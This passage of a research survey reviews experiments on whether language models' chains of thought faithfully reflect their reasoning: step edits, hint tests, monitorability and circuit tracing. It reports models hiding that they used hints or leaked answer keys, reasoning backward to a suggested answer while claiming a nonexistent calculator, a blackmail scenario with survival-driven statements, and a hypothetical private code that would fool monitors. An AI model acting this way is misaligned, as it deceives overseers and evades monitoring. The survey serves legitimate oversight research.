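To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of answers that differ with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On generated addition problems, larger models changed their answers less, and all models changed them less on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully. But the measure partly reflects ability, because a capable model can get a sum right with or without the chain of thought, and its two answers will then match even if it used the chain of thought when it had one.

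### What a model does with a wrong step

Newer studies change one step at a time in longer solutions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted the rest and let the model continue. Another language model then sorted the outcomes. The results for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with nine billion weights, were:

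| Questions | Ignored the error | Repaired it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for it. The type of error does not fully explain this pattern, although the word problems had altered numbers and most of the other errors were false statements. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, the model followed 64.5 percent of the errors. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent on general facts about the world.

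The distinction between ignoring and repairing an error is much less reliable. The sorting model classed between 4 and 89 percent of the continuations that had not followed the error as ignoring it, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. Two human readers, who agreed on nearly every case, judged that many of the supposed repairs had ignored the error. They also found that the 40.9 percent was too high, because the scoring had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, they put the share of followed errors at 24 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, 15 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, which left the order of the three benchmarks unchanged.

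Jia and Mu attribute the 94.5 percent on GSM8K to shortcuts in the activations, which would mean that the written steps don't contribute to the answer. The test doesn't establish this, because the model still has the question and can keep writing, so it may write the correct number again and then use that. Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning as a whole raised GSM8K scores by as much as 67 points, so a model could well need written steps without needing any particular one.

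### Steps that back each other up

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found the same contrast when they deleted single sentences from the written reasoning of 16 models. Writing out its reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on GSM8K by 55 points, yet removing one sentence changed under 4 percent of its answers. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed 0.1 percent of answers, and any single sentence alone was nearly always enough to produce the same answer. The five steps it wrote to explain why the review "very, very slow" is negative all made much the same point.

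Basu and Chakraborty also report that models trained by reinforcement learning need their steps. Their clearest case is OpenAI's o4-mini, which changed its answer after 88 percent of deletions in the review task. This figure is hard to trust because o4-mini repeated its original answer less than 2 percent of the time when given only one of its own sentences. Guessing between positive and negative would match the original answer about half the time. Many of the model's replies probably contained no answer the scoring could detect.

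Redundancy is the main reason a test of single steps can miss a step the model uses. In a summary of their research, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute. Sometimes the answer requires both the step and the text before it, so altering either one spoils the answer. In other cases either is enough, as when a model solves a problem and then checks the result by another method. Altering the check then doesn't change the answer as long as the original solution is intact, even if the model uses both.

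Their full paper, *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), therefore tests each step twice, once with the earlier text intact and once with its numbers altered. The alterations are small, between one and three up or down. After each version the model has to give its answer immediately, and the researchers measure P, the probability of the answer it gave originally. With s for the step, s′ for the altered step, C for the earlier text and C′ for its altered version, the score is

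½ ( |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)| )

Suppose a model computes 12 × 15 = 180 and then checks it with 150 + 30 = 180. Altering the check might lower the probability of 180 from 0.99 to 0.97 if the first calculation is intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 if it isn't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31. Testing only with the first calculation intact would show a drop of 0.02, and the check would probably seem unimportant.

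Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, against about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, whereas Lanham and colleagues reported the opposite trend. Most of the decorative steps were calculations. In two smaller and older models, 12 and 21 percent of the steps in which the model checked its own work were also decorative.

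Deleting steps in bulk is a good check on the score, because redundant steps can't replace each other if they are all removed together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when it had to answer from a solution missing the lowest-scoring half of its steps. Its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed instead. This drop is partly expected, since later steps tend to score higher and may already contain the answer. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on solutions without the low-scoring half. Its solutions to the competition problems shrank from 732 to 488 tokens on average, and it still got 88 percent right.

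### Early and late steps

Where in a chain of thought a step matters most depends on how the experimenter tests it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered one step, for instance from 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, deleted everything after it and measured how sure the model was of the right answer. Let L be the lead of the right answer's score over that of the best wrong answer, in the numbers the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The loss from an edit, in percent, is

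100 × (L_original − L_altered) / |L_original|

The test covered three models with seven to nine billion weights, using 100 problems from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, errors in the written steps caused an average loss of confidence in the right answer of 96 or 97 percent for two of the models and 61 percent for Gemma-2-9B. In logic puzzles about made-up categories, one model lost 84 percent and another 21 percent. Gemma's loss was −52 percent, meaning that the errors made it more confident of the right answer, and it solved 99 percent of these puzzles. The steps still affected Gemma's computation, but they seem to have hindered it in this task.

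Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain and that later steps contribute little. Their step numbers are less uniform. The peak comes at the fifth or sixth of eight steps in the word problems, but for two of the three models it comes at the last step of the logic puzzles. They also point out that when the text stops at the altered step, a small effect may mean either that the model doesn't use that step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

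Jia and Mu let the model continue after an error and found that errors matter less the later they come. Gemma-2-9B followed 33.5 percent of errors placed a quarter of the way through, 27.4 percent of those in the middle and 22.5 percent of those three quarters through. Zhao and colleagues required an immediate answer and found that later steps had more influence. These results are compatible, because an early error has more steps to spread through when the model keeps writing. When the model has to answer at once, the rest of the solution is missing, so an early step often can't help much.

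This problem is especially likely to affect plans. A sentence such as "let me try splitting the area into triangles" contains no result, so it may hardly change an immediate answer, even though it shapes what the model writes next. *Thought Anchors* (2025) avoids the problem by having the model write the rest of its solution many times, both with the sentence and with different sentences in its place. By this measure, plans and changes of approach mattered more than recalled facts and calculations. Zhao and colleagues may therefore be right that calculations make up a large share of the decorative steps, but their low scores for some other steps may be inaccurate.

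### Telling important steps by reading them

If the important steps were easy to recognize, a reader could ignore the rest. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tests whether language models can recognize them. The original model finishes the solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and the step's importance is measured by the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. A step counts as consequential if it very probably changes that rate by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2 percent of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode met this threshold.

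In one competition geometry problem, a model twice wrote that its work might contain an error, in sentences that look almost equally promising. The first time, it questioned its setup of the problem, and its chance of ending at its eventual answer did not change. Much later, it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and that chance rose from 52 to 94 percent.

Readers without special training did badly. Even the best, a model with 27 billion weights, scored about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training readers on examples of consequential steps helped, but mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In wrong solutions, 55 to 60 percent of the half percent of steps that trained readers rated highest were consequential, close to the limit set by the noise. In correct solutions, the figure was 8 to 16 percent, with a limit of about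 72 percent. Trained readers may have done well on wrong solutions partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, which makes it easy to spot. The study did not test human readers.

A step can also be necessary to an argument without counting as consequential. If a model always evaluates a long logical expression correctly, no single step raises its chance of success, because it would have written an equivalent step anyway. The measure finds the places where a solution could have gone differently, and there may be few of these in a problem the model solves reliably.

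### Edited text and the model's own text

An inserted error is usually something the model would not have written at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in a scenario where models may blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. The researchers then had the model itself write many possible next sentences and picked those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail.

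About a quarter of the inserted sentences that the model had not written were not reflected in the text that followed, compared with 11 percent of the model's own sentences. The simplest explanation is that models treat inserted sentences as odd and ignore them. If so, tests that insert text underestimate how much a model depends on what it writes. The model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, which could account for some of the difference.

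When researchers remove a sentence, the model may express the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept replacing sentences until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the text. Plans tended to come back, and removing them permanently had large effects. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail.

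Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) say in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that editing could also exaggerate a model's dependence on its text. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among made-up names and had it write down the name it found at each step. When they replaced a written name with another that led to a different, known answer, the model gave that answer 88 percent of the time. In a second test, they left the text unchanged and replaced one layer's activations at the written name with those from a run in which the model had written the other name. The answer changed as predicted in 77 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when they put the same activations in a random place.

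They treat the smaller figure as correct and the difference as the amount by which editing the text overstates the model's use of the names it writes. But overwriting the activations at one layer is a weaker change than editing the text, because the layers below it still process the original name. Even changing the underlying fact in the prompt by the same method produced the predicted answer only 83 percent of the time. Both tests indicate that this model mostly uses the names it writes. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the activation test gave 68 percent for two lookups and 30 percent for six, so a weaker model may stop using its written steps when the problem gets long.

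### What the tests measure

Of the three conditions for explicit inference, these experiments test whether the model uses what it has written. The condition that the steps be written is met from the start. Editing the steps mostly can't show whether they correctly describe how the model reached its answer, and Jia and Mu acknowledge this by limiting their conclusions to the text's influence on the answer. If the 63 is altered and the answer changes to match, the model may still have found the original 63 by a method other than the one it wrote down. Conversely, the answer may not depend on the text even when the text correctly reports what happened in the activations.

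Some edits give partial evidence about meaning. If replacing 63 with 73 leads to exactly 121, later passes use the number as a quantity. The made-up names give stronger evidence, because the model then had to look up the right facts about the substituted name. An edit can also count against an explanation. If a model's written reasoning gives survival as the reason for choosing blackmail, and blocking every such statement leaves the choice unchanged, the statement probably did not cause the choice. The motive could still have affected the choice through the activations without being mentioned.

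A model that used a consistent private code, such as writing every result 10 too high, would pass most of these tests. It would write 73 for 26 + 37 and still answer 111. If an experimenter raised the 73 to 83, the answer would also rise by 10, to 121, as it would in a model that wrote the true sum. Rewording the sentence would leave the number and the code unchanged. A reader could find this code by checking the addition, but most sentences in a chain of thought don't have a correct value to compare them with.

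## Tests of whether the reasoning names what changed the answer

A reader usually can't check a chain of thought against the process that produced the answer, because nobody knows what that process was. A hint test avoids this problem by adding a possible cause to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors C. If the model answers B without the remark and C with it, the remark probably changed the answer, and the experimenter can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

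### Counting the mentions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to an option it did not choose. With the hints, 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and 20 of those 100 chains of thought mention the hint, a raw rate of 20 percent.

Some of the 100 answers would have switched anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Yanda Chen and colleagues, who ran the best-known hint test at Anthropic in 2025, estimate how many from the switches to other options. Say that 40 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the first answer nor the hinted one. That makes 20 per option, so about 20 of the 100 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well. The hint then explains 80 switches, and the corrected rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. With n options, a share p of answers that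 switch to the hinted option and a share q that switch to any other, the formula is

corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) p))

The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful when the hint is correct. A model that got a question wrong and tries again is more likely to choose the right answer than another wrong one, so some switches that seem to be caused by the hint are just better second attempts. The test still penalizes the model for not mentioning the hint in those cases, even though the hint didn't cause the switch.

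### The first tests

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using a subtler influence than a professor's opinion. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 percent. The chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

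The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which criticizes the conclusions people draw from such work, describes the study as an observational test of a simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. A pattern in the prompt changes the answer without appearing in any of the texts, so comparing these cases holds the reasoning approximately constant. The approximation is rough because the texts still argue for different answers. The pattern could therefore have changed the answer by changing the arguments.

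The models in Turpin's study wrote out their reasoning because a prompt asked them to. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six types of hint. Four were fairly neutral: a professor's opinion, a suggestion that the model had already given a certain answer, a visual pattern that marked one option, and invented metadata that listed the answer. The other two implied misconduct. One contained the grading program's code, and the other told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it.

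Averaged over the six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25 percent of the hints it used, and R1 mentioned 39 percent. For hints that involved unauthorized access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it for brevity. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which may partly explain the difference in length, since harder questions tend to need more text.

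Chen and colleagues expected a model that relied more on its written reasoning to mention hints more often. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. The rate of mentions first rose relative to its starting value, by 63 percent on MMLU and 41 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then leveled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA.

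In another experiment, training rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do so on more than 99 percent of the prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. When asked what increases the risk of cancer, for example, it might first favor the correct answer, then argue at length for fish, the hinted answer. A careful reader could notice the sudden change of mind but would not learn that the hint caused it.

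### More models and more judges

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles and separated harmful hints from helpful ones. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6 percent of cases but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones, rates far above and far below 39 percent. The helpful hints still affected what it wrote, since R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had them. A reader would see a more confident solution without being able to tell why it was more confident.

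In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint and depended on it. It found that the reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model uses for each token explained almost none of the variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion weights but scored 56 and 81 percent.

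Young also scored the same texts in a second way. A program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment, and three other language models judged the texts without a match. The percentages for the five hints that add text to the prompt were:

| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrases first, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
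| it chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| an expert professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| a metadata tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| the automated grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| this answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion ranks second to last by one method and first by the other, probably because the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often in text that seemed to reach the answer independently. Such a mention counts as naming the cause if the reader only wants a warning that an outside opinion was present, but not if the reader wants to know whether that opinion decided the answer.

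The choice of judge also affects the best-known figure, the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported for R1. Young's result for R1 was 74.8 percent. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judge applied a broader definition. An August 2026 rerun of the original test came close to 39 percent with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, but not when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same texts. Much of the difference between 39 and 75 percent may therefore come from how the judge classifies R1's reasoning.

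All these figures are about the reasoning text, which many users never open. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed a wrong hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4 percent of the time, in both texts 32.4 percent, and in neither 11.8 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used such words in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The search was crude, since it counted words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear for other reasons. False matches are also more likely in longer texts, so some of the gap between reasoning and answers may come from length alone.

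### Right hints and wrong hints

In the August 2026 rerun, all 30 models, ten of them versions of Claude, still followed hints, so the test still has something to measure. This contradicts Anthropic's documentation for several later models, which stated that they hardly used the hints any more. The models in the rerun followed wrong hints less often than right ones, and recent Claude models followed wrong hints less than the models of early 2025 had. Among the wrong hints, leaked grading code influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5 most, while a user's stated opinion had almost no effect.

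All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the second attempts described above, so the rerun asked each model every question five times without the hint and dropped any question the model ever got right, about 41 percent of the set. The median difference fell to 19 points, but all 30 models still acknowledged wrong hints more often. A difference of about 21 points also remained when any mention of the hint counted as acknowledgment, even if the answer did not seem to depend on it. The figures for right hints are less certain than those for wrong hints because a right hint can only change a wrong answer, and most of the models got only a few dozen of the MMLU questions wrong.

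Cornish and Rogers found the same pattern. One explanation is that a wrong hint conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise derive, so the text has to address the conflict somehow, while a right hint fits into a derivation that looks complete without it. If so, hint tests that use wrong answers, the most common kind, overestimate how often reasoning reveals its influences.

For many current models, outsiders can no longer run the test properly. All the GPT and Gemini models in the rerun, and the newest Claude models, show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or the summarizer may have left it out. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and their summaries rarely mentioned the hints.

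### Unfaithful or incomplete

Barez and colleagues use the early hint tests as evidence that a chain of thought is not an explanation. They object to papers presenting chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Their standard for a faithful chain of thought has three parts. Its steps must affect the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the result. The text must include all the relevant causes. And the reasoning must be sound by the standards of logic or of its field.

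The last requirement, soundness, is odd because a text could accurately describe bad reasoning. In a version from November 2026, Barez and colleagues write only that one may also expect soundness. Completeness is the requirement that matters for hint tests. They illustrate it with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm and whose perimeter is therefore 30 cm. Someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the source. A reader can see the false sum, but the text presents 32 as the result of a calculation when it came from the prompt.

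Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text that leaves out a hint is incomplete, which is different from being unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose texts left out at least 80 percent of the hints that changed their answers. They then tried to show in three ways that many of these texts were still faithful.

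Their first argument is that many texts pass other measures of faithfulness despite failing the hint test. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20 percent of these texts in many settings, and for up to 60 percent. Another measure involves training the model to forget a single step, then checking whether it answers differently without any written reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts that this method could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

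Like other tests of causal dependence, these measures can't show that the text gives the right reason. The copied 32 in the triangle problem would pass the three-dot test if the model answered 30 without the text. A text can therefore pass and still leave out the cause that a reader most needs to know.

The second argument is that the models mention the hint if they get more chances. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples for each question and calculated how likely it is that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the probability is

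1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor as the hint, one model, Gemma-3-4B, reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The other two stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares that marked the answer, more samples made little difference for any of the three.

A hint can score high at k = 16 even if the model rarely mentions it. If 10 of 100 samples mention the hint, a single text has a 10 percent chance of mentioning it, but 16 texts drawn from the 100 have an 84 percent chance of including at least one mention. To the objection that their measure just picks out the occasional honest text, Zaman and Srivastava answer that chance mentions would have risen similarly for all kinds of hint. But a hint that the model mentions once in a thousand times would stay close to zero at k = 16, so scores can differ just because the model mentions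 some hints less often than others. The abstract also attributes many omissions to tight token limits, although the experiment varied the number of texts and not their length. Chen and colleagues found hints omitted from longer texts, which is evidence against lack of room as the cause.

The third argument is the strongest, and it takes up the possibility left open by Turpin's study, that the hint changes the reasoning and the reasoning then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by mixing prompts and texts. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, c and c_h the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

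direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model gives option C a probability of 0.10 without the hint. If the prompt includes the hint but the model has to use the reasoning it wrote without the hint, the probability rises to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. If the prompt omits the hint but includes the reasoning the model wrote with the hint, the probability rises to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25.

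With the professor as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the texts mentioned the professor. Metadata, which states the answer outright, worked mainly by the direct route, while the black squares worked mainly through the text. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the reasoning written under the influence of metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

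So a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint can still be part of how the hint changes the answer, and calling such texts justifications after the fact is often too simple. Some of the effect may be trivial, however. If the text ends by stating that the answer is C, a model that reads it can copy the letter without following the argument. Even when the argument does lead the model to C, the reader doesn't learn that the model would have argued for B if the prompt had not mentioned the professor.

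The measurements also depend on an inaccurate judge. Only 36 percent of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it caught only 31 percent of the texts that mentioned it. The false positives and misses nearly cancel in the overall rate, but they make the label on any single text unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the first set of tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

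The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Zaman and Srivastava write in their published abstract that they don't claim all chains of thought are faithful, only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful. Barez and colleagues state in the November 2026 version of their paper that a chain of thought need not put every internal computation into words, as long as it discloses the critical causes. The remaining question is whether a hint is a critical cause. This is hard to deny in a hint test, because the experimenter counts only the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, and most of those switches would not have happened without the hint.

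### Clues that take work to use

A model can use a hint that the answer is C without writing any steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid showing its real reasoning. METR tested the idea in 2025 with clues that the model has to decode. For example, instead of naming a letter, the prompt might say that the number of the right option equals the number of nines in 7,849 × 6,358. The product is 49,903,942, which has three nines, so the clue points to C. A model that can't do this multiplication in its activations has to write it out to use the clue, and readers can then see that it did.

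METR found that when the clues were too complex for the model to use without written work, that work nearly always appeared in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites this study and one by Scott Emmons and colleagues to support the general conclusion that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This success differs from mentioning the professor because the model doesn't have to state that it relied on the clue. The calculation is in the text and has no other purpose.

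In October 2026, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* repeated the experiment with eleven models and several families of clue, each at three levels of difficulty, because the original result on complex clues came from a single family. The clues that required written reasoning differed between models. Most of the eleven needed written steps to multiply numbers with several digits, but on the study's measure of this need, Claude Opus 4.8 scored at most 0.12 and GPT-5.5 between 0.44 and 0.56. Most of the models could solve deductive puzzles without written steps, but gpt-oss-120b depended heavily on them, as did OLMo3-32B on the harder puzzles.

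Some models may therefore be able to silently use a clue that others must decode in writing, and the range of such clues grows as models get better at inference without written steps. So far, though, models that weren't told to conceal anything have tended to write out how they decoded a clue, even when they could have done it without writing. This is consistent with the low rates at which models mention simple hints, such as a professor's opinion, because unlike a coded clue, those hints pose no problem to solve in writing.

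### Starting from the stated reason

In a hint test, the experimenter chooses a cause and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the reverse. The experimenter starts with the factor identified as decisive in the chain of thought, changes it in the question, and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Unlike the edits to written steps in the previous section, this test lets the model write new reasoning for the changed question.

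Suppose a model ranks applicant A above applicant B and writes that A's ten years of experience decided it. The experimenter changes the ten years to two and asks again. If the model now prefers B, its behavior fits the reason it gave. If it still prefers A, and this time cites A's degree, the experience was not decisive. Pres and colleagues score the first outcome 0 and the second −1. They treat this test as one case of self-consistency, which requires a model's answers to related questions to fit together and its descriptions of its own behavior to match what it does.

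The method can be used on ordinary questions without a planted hint, and it checks the content of a reason, whereas a hint test checks only for an omission. Answers can change by chance here too, so the experimenter has to ask both versions several times. Changing one fact may also make others implausible. For example, the model may react to the oddity of a senior manager with only two years of experience. The experimenter should also change facts that the reasoning called unimportant, because otherwise a model that reverses its ranking after any change would pass.

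Pres and colleagues suggest also using the score in training, so that models learn to give reasons that predict their behavior. They warn that a model could get a high consistency score in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they would combine the score with the usual rewards for helpful answers. Turpin and colleagues had already trained models in 2025 to mention when they exploit a flaw in a task's scoring. Zaman and Srivastava doubt how far that result extends, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

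A stated reason can pass the counterfactual test and still be only part of the cause. If the applicant's name and ten years of experience both affected the ranking, but the text mentioned only the experience, changing the experience might still change the ranking as predicted. An experimenter would have to suspect the name's influence and change the name to find it.

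## Measurements inside the network while it reasons

Tests that change the prompt or the text reveal only the influences the experimenter thinks to test. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for intermediate results directly.

### Probing, patching and circuit tracing

To build a probe, a researcher records activations on many problems and labels each with the value to look for. In the simplest kind, a trained matrix W multiplies the activation vector h, a trained vector b shifts the result, and the largest entry is the probe's guess:

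guess = argmax (W h + b)

If the probe predicts well on new problems, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. If the probe fails, the information could still be there in a form that this probe can't detect.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. Brauer and colleagues used this method when they copied the stored vectors for dots from one run into another. If the output changes to match the run the vectors came from, something in the copied vectors affected it. But an activation contains many kinds of information, so the test doesn't isolate the one that had the effect. If the output stays the same, the network may have the same information in a second place.

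Circuit tracing tries to follow a computation from input to output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Single neurons usually take part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network that uses 30 million "features" instead. Few of these are active at once, and many stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output, dropped the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand.

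The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap features in the real model and observe how the output changes. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The method also doesn't explain why the network attends to one token rather than another. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. A reasoning model's chain of thought can be thousands of words long.

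### How a model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps, the graph shows two parallel paths. In the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum that ends in 5. The model's answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

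Interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the feature for 6 + 9 was active in text that contains no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

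Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The network does look up the sum of 6 and 9, but the graph contains no carry, because the approximate path handles the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote. It had to learn separately how to add, and training led it to a different method.

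The model gave this explanation on request, after it had already written 95, so the explanation can't have helped to produce that answer. In a chain of thought, the model could have first written that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it carries the 1. Later forward passes could then have used both facts, and the same words might have been an accurate record of the calculation. The result shows that this model could not report what had happened inside a single pass.

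Lindsey and colleagues also traced a few steps that the model wrote before its answer. In one problem it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the network working out the square root of 64, which matched what the model wrote. In another it needed the cosine of 23,423. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no trace of a calculation.

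In a third prompt, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The problem multiplies the cosine by 5, and the network divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model wrote steps that led to that one, but it got the square root right whatever they suggested. The written steps run forward from the cosine, but the network had computed the cosine backward from the hint. A hint test can show that a hint changed the answer, and here tracing also showed how the hint got into the steps. However, this was a single prompt, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find.

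### When the final answer becomes readable

A model can select a word well before writing it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a rhyming line to follow one ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A reasoning model could likewise select an answer early and then write several pages that lead up to it.

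Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They cut the chains of thought at many points and tried to predict the answer that the model would eventually give. They used three methods:

- A probe read the activations of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering made the model choose an option at once.
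- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the option the model had settled on, or none.

On a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain, and the monitor matched them only later. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the best probe was 88 percent accurate on these questions, averaged over all positions in the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA whose questions take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

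Boppana and colleagues quantify the contrast with a measure they call performativity, which is the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rises along the chain and how fast the accuracy of the probe or the forced answers rises.

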